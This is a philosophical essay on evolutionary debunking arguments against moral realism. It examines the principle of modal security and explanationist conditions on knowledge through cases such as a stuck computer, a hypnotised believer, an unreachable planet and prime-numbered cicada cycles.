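People with quite different beliefs could use the same defence. A theist, for example, could use it if she can argue that her theological beliefs are stable and that their contents are necessary if true, and if we grant that those beliefs are true and initially justified.

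It may seem absurd that a believer in astrology could say the same. Clarke-Doane doubts that the believer could show that his beliefs were stable and that astrological truths would be necessary. But if the believer could, Clarke-Doane thinks we should conclude that we were wrong to grant that his beliefs were true and justified, not that modal security is false. This reply seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on what we grant. A debunker may ask why we should grant moral realists what we should not grant astrologers, and modal security provides no reason.

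The argument allows that our moral beliefs might be undermined in other ways, for example by a history of our culture showing that we could easily have had different ones. Clarke-Doane and Baras acknowledge that a debunker can always describe our method so broadly that our moral beliefs qualify as unsafe, since nobody has settled what counts as the same method. They reply that a realist can describe it so narrowly that those beliefs qualify as safe, if they are true. In their view, Harman's Thesis gives us no reason to doubt that our moral beliefs are safe or sensitive, however we describe the method.

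Clarke-Doane has called it "uncertain" whether evidence could undermine our beliefs without giving us reason to doubt their safety or sensitivity. But he does not think refuting modal security would be enough to restore Field's challenge, because it would still be unclear what kind of explanation Field is asking for. In a later book on mathematics, Clarke-Doane argues that the challenge to explain the reliability of our intuitions about axioms arises to the extent that we could easily have had different beliefs.

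## Objections to modal security

A counterexample to modal security would be a case where evidence undermines someone's belief but gives her no reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or that it is safe. Clarke-Doane and Baras construct several possible counterexamples, some of them from critics' examples, and argue that none succeeds.

The simplest objection is about Sara, who has always believed that incest is wrong even when the couple use contraception and it upsets nobody. In an ethics course she realises that she can't give any reason for this belief, so she becomes agnostic. This seems sensible, although she has learned nothing about other possible worlds. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that believing things for no reason is a very unsafe way to form beliefs, so Sara has found a reason to doubt that hers is safe. Or perhaps her reason was that the claim seemed true to her. If it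 still seems true, she may still be justified in believing it. If it no longer does, she has lost a reason, as we do when we forget something, and modal security is only about gaining evidence.

Morris, another student, reads Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* and becomes a moral sceptic. He seems reasonable, even if nothing Joyce reports about evolution bears on whether our moral beliefs are safe or sensitive. Clarke-Doane and Baras think that whether he is reasonable depends on what convinced him. If he took Joyce's word that our moral beliefs are insensitive, he has expert testimony that they are, which can undermine his beliefs even if it is misleading. If Joyce instead persuaded him that modal security is false, Morris is still justified in his moral beliefs and is only mistaken about modal security. He is like a student who reads Descartes, concludes that justification requires infallibility,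 and stops believing that he has hands. This verdict may be right if modal security is true, but it gives us no reason to think that it is.

### Jan's computer

Jan uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime, and he has good reason to trust it. Then he learns that it was stuck for the last ten numbers he entered and would have answered "prime" whatever they were. All ten are in fact prime. Clarke-Doane and Baras agree that what he learned undermines his ten beliefs. But a prime number could not have been composite, and a computer stuck on "prime" could not easily have given another answer, so the beliefs may seem safe.

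They reply by appealing to the clause about similar propositions. Jan could easily have entered a composite number, such as 91 (7 × 13), and the computer would have told him it was prime. He could therefore easily have formed a false belief about a similar matter by the same method, so his beliefs about the ten primes are unsafe after all.

This reply seems principled, because we need the clause anyway to deal with the woman who calculates tips by a bad rule, and because it identifies something wrong with trusting a stuck computer. But the reply works only if Jan could easily have entered a composite number. Suppose he was copying ten numbers from a worksheet that his school has used unchanged for fifty years, and that the computer can get stuck only on "prime". He could not easily have got a false answer then, but he still ought to ignore the answers he got.

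Clarke-Doane and Baras reply to cases like this that if the worlds where the believer goes wrong are close, her belief is unsafe, and if they are distant, it is hard to see why she should care about them. But Jan can be worried without caring about distant worlds. He wants to know whether 97 is prime, and the computer's answer no longer gives him a reason to think that it is.

### Aya's random numbers

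Clarke-Doane and Baras also consider a case, adapted from David Faraci, in which a false answer is impossible. Aya consults a computer about which numbers are prime, and its answers are correct. In every possible world, she forms her beliefs about primes by consulting this computer, and it gives the same answers. She then gets evidence that the computer has been using a random number generator. Several philosophers think this evidence undermines her beliefs, even though neither the beliefs nor the truths could have been different.

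If Aya can't help believing what she does, it may make no sense to say that she ought to stop. Clarke-Doane and Baras therefore allow, at Faraci's suggestion, some worlds where she suspends judgement, as long as there are none where she has a false belief.

They then argue that Aya may have a reason to doubt that her beliefs are safe, depending on how we describe her method. If her method is consulting a computer that gives the same answers in every world, it is safe. But we could also describe it as trusting a random number generator to answer mathematical questions, which would normally lead to many false beliefs. Perhaps we think she should give up her beliefs because we have this broader description in mind.

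This may explain our reaction, but it doesn't show that Aya's beliefs are unsafe. Even on the broader description, they are unsafe only if in some close world she trusts a random number generator and gets a false answer, and by stipulation there are no such worlds at all. The reply seems to work only if we don't take this stipulation seriously.

This reply could also help the debunker. On this reply, Aya's new evidence matters because it shows that she has been using a generally unsafe kind of method. A debunker can say the same about Harman's Thesis, the claim that the truth of our moral beliefs plays no part in explaining why we hold them. Wishful thinking and inferring the number of fish from the trade deficit also produce beliefs in ways that have nothing to do with their truth, and those beliefs are often false. Clarke-Doane and Baras claim that Harman's Thesis gives us no reason to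 doubt that our moral beliefs are safe, however we describe our method. But if "trusting a random number generator" is a fair description of what Aya does, they need to explain why we can't fairly be described as "forming beliefs in a way that has nothing to do with their truth".

Clarke-Doane and Baras also argue that the example is incoherent, and this reply is more convincing. Saying that something is metaphysically necessary doesn't make it so. People obviously could form beliefs about primes in other ways, and a device that gives the same correct answers in every possible world is not a random number generator. If Aya has evidence that it is one, she also has evidence that it could easily have given wrong answers, so she has a reason to doubt that her beliefs are safe.

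### Cases without randomness

This defeats the example as it stands, but a critic doesn't need randomness or fixed answers in every possible world. Safety concerns only close worlds, so the critic needs only a believer who could not easily have believed anything else.

Christopher Noonan argues that defenders of modal security can't dismiss every counterexample as incoherent. To defend our moral beliefs, they have to allow that we may have been almost bound to hold beliefs that are necessarily true but whose truth plays no part in explaining why we hold them. If that is coherent, there should also be simpler coherent cases with the same features. Noonan constructs one and concludes that it supports explanationism.

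We can get a fairly simple case by changing the example of the woman hypnotised into believing that the thousandth decimal digit of pi is 9. Suppose the hypnotist has been obsessed with the number 9 and the thousandth decimal place since childhood, and has never cared about any other digit or place. He could not easily have made her believe anything else about pi, and the digit could not have been anything but 9. So the method she actually used could not easily have given her a false belief about that digit or a similar matter. But when she learns how she got the belief, she should surely give it up until she can look the digit up.

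A defender of modal security could say that hypnosis is in general an unsafe way to form mathematical beliefs, but the debunker could then describe our way of forming moral beliefs just as broadly. The defender could instead say that the woman may keep her belief, but that is very hard to accept.

### Whether modal security is idle

Learning about the hypnotist does, in a sense, give the woman a reason to doubt that her belief is safe. She no longer has any good reason to think that the digit is 9, and if it isn't, her belief is false and therefore unsafe. If this is enough for modal security, the case is not a counterexample, but we then learn very little from the principle.

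Clarke-Doane and Baras trace this worry about triviality to an attractive view of justification, that a belief is justified to the extent that we should expect it to be true. On this view, evidence matters only when it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is true, and we never need to ask what the believer thinks in other possible worlds. The view also explains why you can still justifiably believe that you have hands even if a mad scientist nearly put your brain in a vat. You have no reason to think that your belief is false, even though you could easily have been wrong.

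The distinction between direct and indirect reasons is meant to give safety and sensitivity a larger role. If Abe says that a bridge is closed and Ben says that Abe is unreliable, Ben's remark is supposed to bear directly on whether it is safe to trust Abe, and only indirectly on whether the bridge is closed.

It is not clear that this makes safety important in its own right. If "Abe is unreliable" means he could easily tell you something false, Ben's remark is directly about safety. But it might only mean much of what Abe says is false. Clarke-Doane and Baras suggest that on other accounts of unreliability, too, Ben's remark would arguably be a reason to doubt that trusting Abe is safe. Perhaps it would, but you would have that doubt because you think Abe is often wrong. That thought seems enough to explain why you should stop believing him, without mentioning safety.

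### Korman and Locke's dilemma

Korman and Locke conclude that each principle they examine is either too strong, because it misses clear cases of undermining, or too weak to stop the debunker. Basic Security requires only that the evidence leave us unjustified in thinking the belief is secure, and Dan's belief about promises showed that this is too weak.

One could strengthen Basic Security by saying that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to believe that the belief is not secure. Korman and Locke call this Rebutting Security. It would stop the debunker, who should admit that our moral beliefs may well be secure if they happen to be true. But it gives the wrong result in the case that led Clarke-Doane and Baras to their recursive version, where Cas tells you that Ben, who vouched for Abe, is unreliable. (Korman and Locke's version is about whether worms are insects, rather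 than about the bridge.) You no longer have good reason to think that Abe is reliable, but you have no reason to think that he isn't. So Cas has given you no reason to believe that your belief about the bridge is insecure. Rebutting Security therefore implies that Cas has not undermined that belief, which is clearly wrong.

We might allow for Cas by revising the principle to require only that the evidence count against the security of some belief in a series: your belief about the bridge, your belief that this first belief is secure, and so on. Cas does give you reason to think that the second belief, which you hold on Ben's word, is insecure. But Korman and Locke point out that people rarely have beliefs about whether their beliefs are secure. Cas would still have undermined your belief about the bridge if you had never thought about its security.

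The recursive version, which Clarke-Doane and Baras officially accept, handles Cas correctly but doesn't stop the debunker. Evidence can satisfy it by undermining our belief that the belief in question is secure. Korman and Locke argue that a debunker can say Harman's Thesis does this to our moral beliefs, just as she can with Basic Security.

Clarke-Doane and Baras would object that the chain of undermining has to end in a direct reason to doubt safety or sensitivity. Korman and Locke suspect that Clarke-Doane and Baras meant to defend a stricter principle that says this, and that the recursive wording fails to express it. On one natural reading, a reason to doubt something is direct if it doesn't work through a reason to doubt something else. Suppose Cas tells you that somebody who neither knew nor cared whether the bridge was closed bribed Abe to say that it was. You should stop believing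 Abe. But you doubt that your belief is secure only because you doubt that Abe was saying what he thought, so your reason isn't direct. The stricter principle therefore wrongly implies that you can keep your belief.

Noonan suggested another version to Korman and Locke, on which a reason to doubt that a belief is secure may work through other doubts, as long as it doesn't work only through doubt about the belief itself. This version gives the right result in the bribe case. But a debunker can say that Harman's Thesis also gives us reason not to believe that we have any obligations at all, and that this gives us another way to doubt that our belief about promises is secure. We could respond by excluding doubts that arise from any moral belief, but we would then need to say which beliefs belong to the same kind, which Clarke-Doane admits he can't do in general. The debunker could also fairly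 ask what reason there is to accept the exclusion, other than that it makes her argument fail.

The dilemma is serious for anyone who wants to use modal security to refute Debunkers' Thesis. Korman and Locke claim to have shown only that nobody has yet formulated a principle that avoids it, not that no principle could. They also think we have no reason to keep looking, since Basic Security already fits the clear cases. But Basic Security doesn't support debunkers either. Debunkers can use it to say that once Harman's Thesis has undermined our moral beliefs, it also undermines our confidence that they are secure. They still have to explain why Harman's Thesis undermines our moral beliefs.

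### Knowledge as an achievement

Michael Klenk offers an explanation of this kind in *Debunking, epistemic achievement, and undermining defeat*. He starts from a principle that Clarke-Doane and Baras use, that evidence can undermine a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is knowledge. Klenk adds the converse, that if we learn a justified belief isn't knowledge, we lose our justification for it. He thinks anyone who denies this would have to allow thoughts like "the bridge is closed, but I don't know whether it is", which seem irrational. So if a belief can be safe and sensitive without being knowledge, we might learn that it isn't knowledge and have to give it up, even with no reason to doubt that it is safe or sensitive.

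To show that such beliefs exist, Klenk relies on the view that knowledge is a kind of achievement. An archer who hits the target by shooting well deserves credit for the hit. Similarly, when someone knows something, her own cognitive ability is a significant part of why she is right. The view allows for knowledge gained from other people, because learning from them takes some ability to tell when to rely on them.

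Klenk then imagines Estrella, a princess who believes everything in her green book purely because she loves green. The king has decreed that only true mathematical statements may go into it, and the court mathematicians never make a mistake. The king can also predict which book she will like, so she would not have believed a different one. Her beliefs are sensitive because they are about necessary truths, and they are safe because the king ensures that whatever she reads in such a book is true. But she is not right because of her abilities, so on the achievement view she knows none of it.

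In the moral case, natural selection takes the place of the king. If it made us almost certain to hold some moral beliefs, and those beliefs are necessarily true, then they are safe and sensitive. But Klenk argues that if this is all we learn about them, we learn that we deserve no credit for being right, and so that we lack moral knowledge.

Even if Estrella has no knowledge, finding out about the king probably would not undermine her beliefs. If she learned the whole story, she would have an excellent reason to believe the book, because it was written by expert mathematicians who never make mistakes. If she learned only that she had been trusting a book for its colour, she should stop believing it, but she would also have a reason to doubt that her beliefs were safe. Neither discovery would take away her justification without also giving her a reason to doubt that her beliefs are safe.

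The converse of the translation is also questionable. Many people think someone with one ticket in a large lottery can reasonably believe it will lose while admitting that she doesn't know this. If they are right, learning that a belief isn't knowledge doesn't always undermine it.

Klenk also argues that modal security would make our fundamental moral beliefs impossible to undermine, which realists should find uncomfortable, since nearly everyone thinks we can be wrong even about fundamental moral questions. This seems to overstate what the principle implies. Its defenders allow that history or anthropology might show that we could easily have had different moral beliefs, and that this would be a reason to doubt the ones we have.

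Klenk doesn't claim that evolution in fact undermines our moral beliefs. Someone who did would have to show that our cognitive abilities contributed too little to our being right, and this depends on what counts as a cognitive ability. A realist might say that sympathy and careful reflection count, even if natural selection gave them to us.

### Evidence that we are unreliable

Koon defends debunking without relying on a theory of knowledge. He appeals to higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well we can judge a subject rather than about the subject itself. In one of his examples, a colleague tells Alex that she has put a drug in his coffee that makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese. On his way home, Alex sees three geese in a field. He can't reassure himself by reasoning that he sees geese and therefore isn't hallucinating. He has to set aside what he seems to see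 and ask how likely he is to be right given everything else he knows.

According to Koon, we lose our justification for our beliefs about a subject if the balance of independent evidence suggests that our way of forming them is unreliable. He does not require independent evidence that it is reliable, which would lead to general scepticism because we can't check the senses as a whole without using them. We have no independent evidence that our senses are unreliable, but Koon thinks we do have such evidence about our way of forming moral beliefs.

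Koon gets this evidence from evolution. Natural selection favoured our moral sense because it helped our ancestors cooperate, not because it gave them true beliefs about independent moral facts. Something that evolved for one task will usually be no good at another task picked at random. The heart, for example, is good at pumping blood but can't do arithmetic. A realist will reply that the tasks are not so different here, since morality has a lot to do with cooperation. Koon answers that this belief rests only on our moral sense, which we can't rely on while its reliability is in question. *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2024) rejects explanations like Enoch's for the same reason, since they assume that something such as survival or well-being is good.

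Vavova also thinks that independent evidence is important, but she argues that debunkers can't use it to show that we are probably mistaken about morality. They would have to show that the useful moral beliefs differ from the true ones, and they can't do this without assuming something about which moral beliefs are true.

Koon replies with the case of Pete. A physicist hands Pete a box that clicks and tells him it detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. Pete calls the manufacturer and learns the box is a faulty metronome. He should stop believing that it detects these fields, although he still has no idea what they are like.

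Pete should stop trusting the box. But his only reason for trusting it was the physicist's word, which the call to the manufacturer has discredited. We can therefore explain why he should stop by his losing his reason to think the box is reliable, whereas Koon's principle requires a reason to think it is unreliable. Koon can answer that, in our experience, devices seldom do jobs that nobody built them for. This is some evidence about the box, but it is harder to say how much it tells us about morality, since we would be treating the discovery of moral truths as if it were a task chosen at random.

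Another of Koon's examples tests modal security more directly. An alien people feel a duty to stay out of certain regions of their planet. Scientists from Earth find huge deposits of lead there and conclude that the lead was once radioactive thorium. The thorium would have caused mutations in the aliens' reproductive cells, so selection favoured those who stayed away. It seems clear that if the aliens learn this, they should stop believing that the regions are forbidden, at least if they think of the prohibition as an independent fact.

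Suppose the aliens could not easily have evolved to feel differently, and that if it is wrong to enter such places, this is a necessary truth. Then their belief is safe and sensitive if it is true, so Clarke-Doane and Baras's defence of our moral beliefs would work for the aliens too. Clarke-Doane and Baras could reply, as Clarke-Doane does about astrology, that we should never have granted that the aliens' belief was true and justified. That may be so, but the aliens would find it as natural to grant this about their belief as we do about our own moral beliefs.

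However, Koon doesn't need to deny modal security. If independent evidence suggests that our moral sense is unreliable, it gives us reason to think many of our moral beliefs are false, even if it doesn't show which ones. This is also a reason to doubt that they are safe. A debunker who follows Koon should therefore reject the claim that Harman's Thesis gives us no reason to think our moral beliefs are false, which is the second step of the argument against Debunkers' Thesis. The disagreement is then about whether we may rely on our moral beliefs when we judge how reliable they are.

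Koon also argues that evolution resembles roulette in some important ways, and that we should distrust a belief from a roulette wheel. This argument also fits modal security, since such a belief could easily have been different. But a debunker who makes it can't also say that natural selection was bound to give us our moral beliefs.

One objection is that debunkers undermine their own argument. They rely on a principle about when we should give up our beliefs, and evolution presumably influenced our views about that too. Koon replies that we know very little about how our standards for belief evolved. He also imagines Eric, who learns that he has taken a drug that distorts his thinking about all normative questions, including what he should believe. Eric reasonably gives up the moral conclusions he has just reached. He also has reason to distrust the principle that led him to give them up,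 but this doesn't make his moral conclusions any more trustworthy.

Koon says his least secure assumption is that we must set aside our moral beliefs and intuitions entirely when we ask whether they are reliable. Thomas Kelly and others think we should consider all our evidence, including evidence whose value is in dispute. If they are right, our conviction that it is wrong to torture children counts against the evidence from evolution and may outweigh it. Koon says he has no decisive argument against Kelly's view, but he points out that even on that view, evidence that we are unreliable often undermines our beliefs.

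## Explanationist conditions on knowledge and justification

The woman hypnotised into believing that the thousandth decimal digit of pi is 9 should give up her belief even if the hypnotist could not easily have chosen another digit. She has the belief because of the hypnotist's obsession, and the actual digit has nothing to do with it. Explanationists think that learning this is enough to undermine her belief, and that we don't need to ask how things might have gone differently.

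### Five versions of the view

The title of Tomas Bogardus and Will Perrin's *Knowledge Is Believing Something Because It's True* is more or less their thesis, and the briefest statement of the view. In Gettier's example, Smith's belief that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona is true because Brown is in Barcelona. But Brown's being there is no part of why Smith believes it, so he doesn't know it. The view resembles Goldman's causal theory but doesn't require a causal connection, since not every explanation is causal. In an example of Lutz's, a statue exists because a lump exists in the form of a statue, but the lump doesn't cause the statue. So moral beliefs don't fail the condition just because moral facts have no effects, though a non-naturalist still has to say how those facts could explain our beliefs.

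David Faraci defends a similar account of what it is for a belief to be true by coincidence. Roughly, a belief is not true by coincidence if it stands in the right sort of explanatory relation to the truth. He offers this as the condition missing in Gettier's cases, so he too is concerned with knowledge. If we take Bogardus and Perrin's formula literally, a common explanation of belief and fact isn't enough, since something can explain both without the fact being why I believe it. On Faraci's account, whether a common explanation is enough depends on which explanatory relations are of the right sort.

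Non-naturalists hold that moral facts neither explain our moral beliefs nor are explained by them. In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, Korman and Locke (2020) argue that once non-naturalists accept this, they are no longer justified in their moral beliefs, even if some further thing explains both the beliefs and the facts.

Lutz argues from a condition on knowledge to a condition on justification. Suppose Anna sees a cat on a mat. The cat explains her visual experience, and she bases her belief on that experience. Lutz thinks that knowing something without inferring it requires a direct explanatory connection between the fact and the mental states on which we base our belief. He adds that we must be able to be in these states even if the belief were false, as Anna could seem to see a cat that wasn't there. On his view, a common explanation of the fact and those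 states is enough only for things we infer.

Lutz reaches a conclusion about justification by assuming, much like Klenk, that we lose our justification for a belief if we learn that it lacks something external that knowledge requires. The lottery example casts doubt on this assumption, but Lutz can also appeal to the way evidence stops supporting a belief when something else explains the evidence. Suppose you think it has rained because the pavement is wet. If you then learn that the pavement is wet only because a street-cleaning lorry has just gone by, the wetness no longer supports your belief. Similarly, if evolution and upbringing completely explain why cruelty seems wrong to us, and we can't infer from them that it is wrong, its seeming wrong may no longer be evidence that it is. A realist can make the inference if she may assume that causing pain for fun is wrong, but Lutz allows only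 background information that doesn't rest on the evidence in question.

Like Field, Bhogal thinks it counts against a theory if it leaves a striking match unexplained. This is a claim about choosing between theories, and he doesn't take sides on whether any particular moral belief is justified or counts as knowledge. A common explanation would in principle satisfy him, but he argues elsewhere that third-factor explanations don't succeed.

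### A planet out of reach

Field compared the platonist to someone who claims that nearly all their beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are true, although nothing explains how. He wrote that we should accept such a claim "only as a last resort". A planet no one has visited would be a better example, because people do visit villages in Nepal.

Suppose a planet is so far away that no light from it has ever reached us. Nadia believes, correctly, that it has three moons, that its largest sea is in the north and that there is a volcano on its equator. Once she learns that nobody on Earth has ever had any contact with the planet, even indirectly, it would be absurd for her to keep these beliefs. The obvious explanationist account is that the planet doesn't explain her beliefs and her beliefs don't explain the planet.

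In one sense, Nadia's beliefs and the planet have a common explanation, because the Big Bang led to both. Lutz uses this to argue that a common cause can't in general be enough. Almost any two things have one if we go back far enough, including Smith's belief about Barcelona and Brown's being there. Almost every belief would therefore meet a condition that required only a common cause, so failing that condition can't be what is wrong with Nadia's beliefs.

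But a modalist can also say what is wrong with Nadia's beliefs. Suppose they come from her dreams. She could easily have dreamed of two moons instead of three, so her belief that there are three is unsafe. If there had been only two, she would have dreamed of three anyway, so her belief is also insensitive. Modalists and explanationists agree that she should give it up.

We can make the belief safe by supposing that everyone in Nadia's family has a gene that gives them exactly these dreams and no others, and that the planet has had its moons for billions of years and could not easily have lost or gained one. It still seems absurd for her to trust the dreams. But her belief is insensitive, so learning about the gene gives her a reason to doubt its sensitivity, which is all that modal security requires of evidence that undermines a belief. A counterexample would need facts that couldn't have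 been different, and the planet could have had more or fewer than three moons.

The example therefore supports explanationism less than it first appears to. Everyone can agree about Nadia and still disagree about basic moral principles, which are necessary if they are true. The modalist says that our moral beliefs don't share the defect in Nadia's belief, because beliefs in necessary truths are automatically sensitive. The explanationist says that Nadia's belief was defective because it had nothing to do with the planet, not because there might have been a different number of moons, and that our belief that cruelty is wrong has just as little to do with the moral facts if non-naturalists are right about them.

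### Whether the connection matters in itself

Clarke-Doane and Baras think that a natural argument for explanationism actually supports modal security. As Bhogal describes their reasoning, beliefs that are connected with the facts are usually also safe and sensitive. For example, if Anna sees the rain, the rain explains her belief that it is raining, and she would have noticed if it had stopped. When we learn that a belief has no such connection, we usually have good reason to suspect that it is unsafe or insensitive. So we come to think that the connection itself matters, when it is only a sign of safety and sensitivity.

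Bhogal notes that the explanationist can reverse this and say that safety and sensitivity are only signs of an explanatory connection, as Korman and Locke tentatively do. To decide who is right, it seems we have to look at beliefs that have an explanatory connection to the facts but aren't safe and sensitive, or that are safe and sensitive but lack the connection.

Some beliefs are explanatorily connected to the facts but fail a modal test. Korman and Locke use an example of Jonathan Vogel's that works much like White's juror. You know that Omar has new shoes, and you infer that you aren't mistaken about this. This second belief is insensitive, because you would have held it even if you had been mistaken. A modalist might say that insensitivity undermines a belief only when there is also no explanatory connection, but then the missing connection seems to be what undermines the belief.

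Lutz uses an example to argue that knowledge doesn't require safety. You check your bank account online. A hacker was about to empty it and leave a fake balance on the screen, but he had just won the lottery and decided not to bother. Lutz thinks you know how much money you have, although you could very easily have been wrong. The real balance explains the figure on your screen. I suspect not everyone would call this knowledge.

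Neither example refutes modal security, which doesn't imply that every unsafe or insensitive belief is undermined. A counterexample would be a belief that passes the modal tests and is undermined anyway. The hypnotist's victim is one example, and Korman and Locke give another. Jack sees streaks in a cloud chamber, a box of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails. He believes that protons cause the streaks because some Martians told him so. He then learns that the Martians have never done any physics. They just like the sound of the word "proton", and a law of Martian psychology makes them like it.

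Jack would convince nobody by arguing that he could not easily have been wrong, on the grounds that he could not easily have been told anything else and that protons cause these streaks as a matter of natural law. Korman and Locke say that he has already lost his justification for the premise that protons cause the streaks, by accepting that he believes it for reasons unconnected with what causes them.

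Korman and Locke think the realist who argues that her moral beliefs are safe makes the same mistake, though they don't think she begs the question. They agree with her that we may start by trusting our moral beliefs without independent evidence that they are reliable, just as we trust our senses and memory. So, unlike Koon, they don't need a rule requiring us to set our moral beliefs aside. They think she was entitled to her moral beliefs until she accepted that those beliefs have no explanatory connection to the moral facts.

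This also gives them an answer to Clarke-Doane's question about how evidence could undermine beliefs that we judge were all but bound to be true. They reply that evidence can take away our reasons for that judgement. After talking to the Martians, Jack can no longer tell whether his belief was bound to be true, even though he has no evidence that it was bound to be false.

A modalist can object that because the Martians choose words for their sound, they could easily have told Jack something false about another particle. We can rule this out, as we did with the hypnotist, by supposing that "proton" is the only word they have ever cared about.

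### Protons, electrons and choosing a theory

Bhogal thinks the dispute about single beliefs has reached a standoff, and he tries to settle a related one by looking at physics. Protons and electrons have charges of exactly the same size, about 1.602 × 10<sup>−19</sup> coulombs, though one is positive and the other negative. Imagine a theory with one basic law that gives the charge of the proton, another that gives the charge of the electron, and nothing to connect the two laws. (Actual physics does better, because it gives reasons to think that charge comes only in whole units.)

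According to this theory, the charges could not easily have failed to match, because that would have required different laws of nature. Bhogal calls this the analogue of safety for matches that have nothing to do with belief. The analogous test for sensitivity is whether one charge would have been different if the other had been. Many philosophers think that a particle with another charge would not have been an electron. If so, electrons could not have had a different charge, and the match passes this test automatically, just as beliefs in necessary truths do.

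But the imagined theory seems bad because it leaves the match unexplained. Bhogal adds a real example, the Higgs boson, whose mass is small because very different contributions to it nearly cancel out. Many physicists regard this as a problem and look for new physics that would explain it. They would not be satisfied if told that the laws require the cancellation. He argues that if a physical theory has to explain a striking match whatever its modal features, so does non-naturalism.

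This seems right about the charges, and it gives us good reason to doubt that a realist answers Field's challenge merely by showing that her beliefs are safe and sensitive. Bhogal mentions one possible difference, which is that both charges are fixed by law, whereas the moral match is between necessary facts and contingent beliefs. But he can't see how a modalist would use this, and the contingency of our beliefs seems if anything to make the match more surprising.

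Bhogal concludes that a committed non-naturalist is under pressure to deny that our moral beliefs match the moral facts, and so to believe that most of them are false. That seems stronger than the argument allows. Someone who stops believing that two coins are linked doesn't have to believe that they will usually land differently. Bhogal also grants that a theory with enough other successes might survive an unexplained coincidence, so a non-naturalist like Enoch can accept the argument and count it as a loss of plausibility points. Since Bhogal says nothing about when a belief is undermined, someone could agree with him about what counts against a theory and still accept modal security.

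### The future and general truths

The explanatory condition, like the old causal theory, has trouble with beliefs about the future and with generalisations. In an example that Korman and Locke take from Goldman, you see a fire in the fireplace and infer that smoke is coming out of the chimney. The smoke doesn't explain your belief, and your belief doesn't explain the smoke, but you have no reason to give up the belief. So the condition can't be that each belief must explain, or be explained by, the fact it is about.

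Korman and Locke suggest a weaker condition, that the belief must be connected with some facts in the domain it is about. Your belief that smoke is coming out of a chimney now meets this condition because having seen smoke come out of chimneys before helps explain it, and many past deaths likewise help explain our belief that all human beings are mortal. The belief that the sun will set in the west tomorrow is a harder case. It passes if it is about sunsets and the west, since we have seen the sun set there before, but it fails if it is also about the future, because no future fact explains anything we believe now. Korman and Locke admit that they need an account of which domains count, and that it has to exclude the future.

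To challenge moral realism, the explanationist condition also has to count against moral beliefs. The belief that cruelty is wrong is partly about cruelty, and cruelty has plenty of effects on what we believe. A realist could say that this connection is enough. The explanationist has to answer that the belief is also about wrongness, and that a connection with cruelty doesn't make up for the lack of one with wrongness, even though a connection with past sunsets does make up for the lack of one with tomorrow's sunset.

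Defining a domain as a kind of fact, not a time or a place, is a natural way to draw the line, but it gives the wrong result about Nadia. It does separate tomorrow's sunset from wrongness, since we have dealt with many sunsets, whereas no fact about wrongness has ever explained anything if non-naturalism is true. But if places aren't domains, Nadia's belief that the planet has three moons is about moons, and our own moon may well help to explain it, since she probably wouldn't dream of moons if she had never heard of one. The condition would then no longer require her to give up her belief. If we do treat the planet as a domain, the condition requires us to stop believing that loose rocks fall there, which we have good reason to believe.

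Lutz's version handles these cases better because its requirements depend on how we arrive at a belief. We infer that rocks fall on the planet from what we know about rocks and gravity, and that the sun will set in the west from the sunsets we have seen. In each case, we start from things we know through a direct connection. Nadia doesn't infer her belief about the three moons from anything, so she needs a direct connection and has none. This also suggests why a common cause is sometimes enough. The fire explains both the smoke and your belief that there is smoke, and you have learned from experience that fires make smoke.

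A realist could claim the same exemption by saying that we infer our moral principles. Lutz leaves this open. But if we infer them from other moral claims, we can ask how we know those claims. If we infer them from non-moral claims, we have to cross Hume's gap between is and ought, and most non-naturalists don't think logic or ordinary induction can take us across it.

### Logic and mathematics

Goldman avoided the problem of mathematical knowledge by limiting his theory to empirical beliefs. Lutz thinks this was a mistake, because beliefs about mathematics can be true by accident too. For example, a pill or a blow to the head could make someone believe a theorem. If an explanatory condition accounts for what is wrong with an accidentally true belief about cats, we should expect it to do the same for one about numbers.

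Lutz suggests that facts about how our ideas are related can explain our thoughts without causing them. Perhaps being unmarried is part of the idea of a bachelor. If so, this relation partly makes up the mental state of anyone who thinks about bachelors, which could help to explain why she believes that they are unmarried. The explanation is like that of a statue by the lump that makes it up.

This may work for bachelors, but it doesn't work for numbers as a platonist understands them. If numbers are objects that exist whether or not anyone thinks about them, facts about them aren't relations between our ideas. Korman and Locke accept that their argument seems to apply equally to Balaguer's full-blooded platonism, which Field thought was a satisfactory answer to his challenge. So an explanationist asks more of the platonist than Field did.

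It is uncomfortable to tell platonists that they should stop believing that 2 + 2 = 4. Korman and Locke sometimes go further and count someone as having made the damaging concession even if she only suspends judgement about whether there is a connection. A philosopher who can't decide between platonism and its rivals may well be in this position, and it is very hard to believe that she should give up arithmetic until she decides. Their official condition avoids this result because it applies only to someone who believes there is no connection.

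Logic may be a worse problem, because the explanationist uses it to argue against the realist. Suppose your keys are either on the table or in your coat, and they aren't on the table. You conclude that they are in your coat, and you find them there. They are there because you left them there, and it isn't obvious that the inference's validity helps explain why you find them, though validity may seem to be why you trust this kind of inference. If validity adds nothing to the explanation, explanationists have to choose between giving up logic and admitting that some beliefs about objective matters need no connection with the facts.

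### Why mathematics might pass and morality fail

Harman contrasted a physicist who sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton" with someone who sees children set fire to a cat and thinks this is wrong. The proton helps to explain why the physicist sees the trail, and so why she has her thought. We don't seem to need a moral fact to explain the other person's thought, or Anna's thought about the man who kicked a dog. Jack has the same belief about protons as the physicist, but in this respect his belief is more like the moral one.

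Mathematics is somewhere in between. Numbers don't cause the trails in a cloud chamber, but physicists use numbers to explain them. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that if our best scientific theories require numbers, we should believe in numbers for much the same reason that we believe in protons. Alan Baker gives the well-known example of some North American cicadas that emerge only every 13 or 17 years. One proposed explanation is that 13 and 17 are prime, so the cicadas seldom emerge in the same years as predators with shorter cycles. A cicada with a 12-year cycle would meet every predator that appears every two, three, four or six years. If this explanation is right, a fact about prime numbers helps to explain the cicadas' life cycles, though it doesn't cause anything.

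However, explaining the cicadas doesn't explain our beliefs about prime numbers. The explanationist's condition requires the facts about numbers to be part of why we hold those beliefs.

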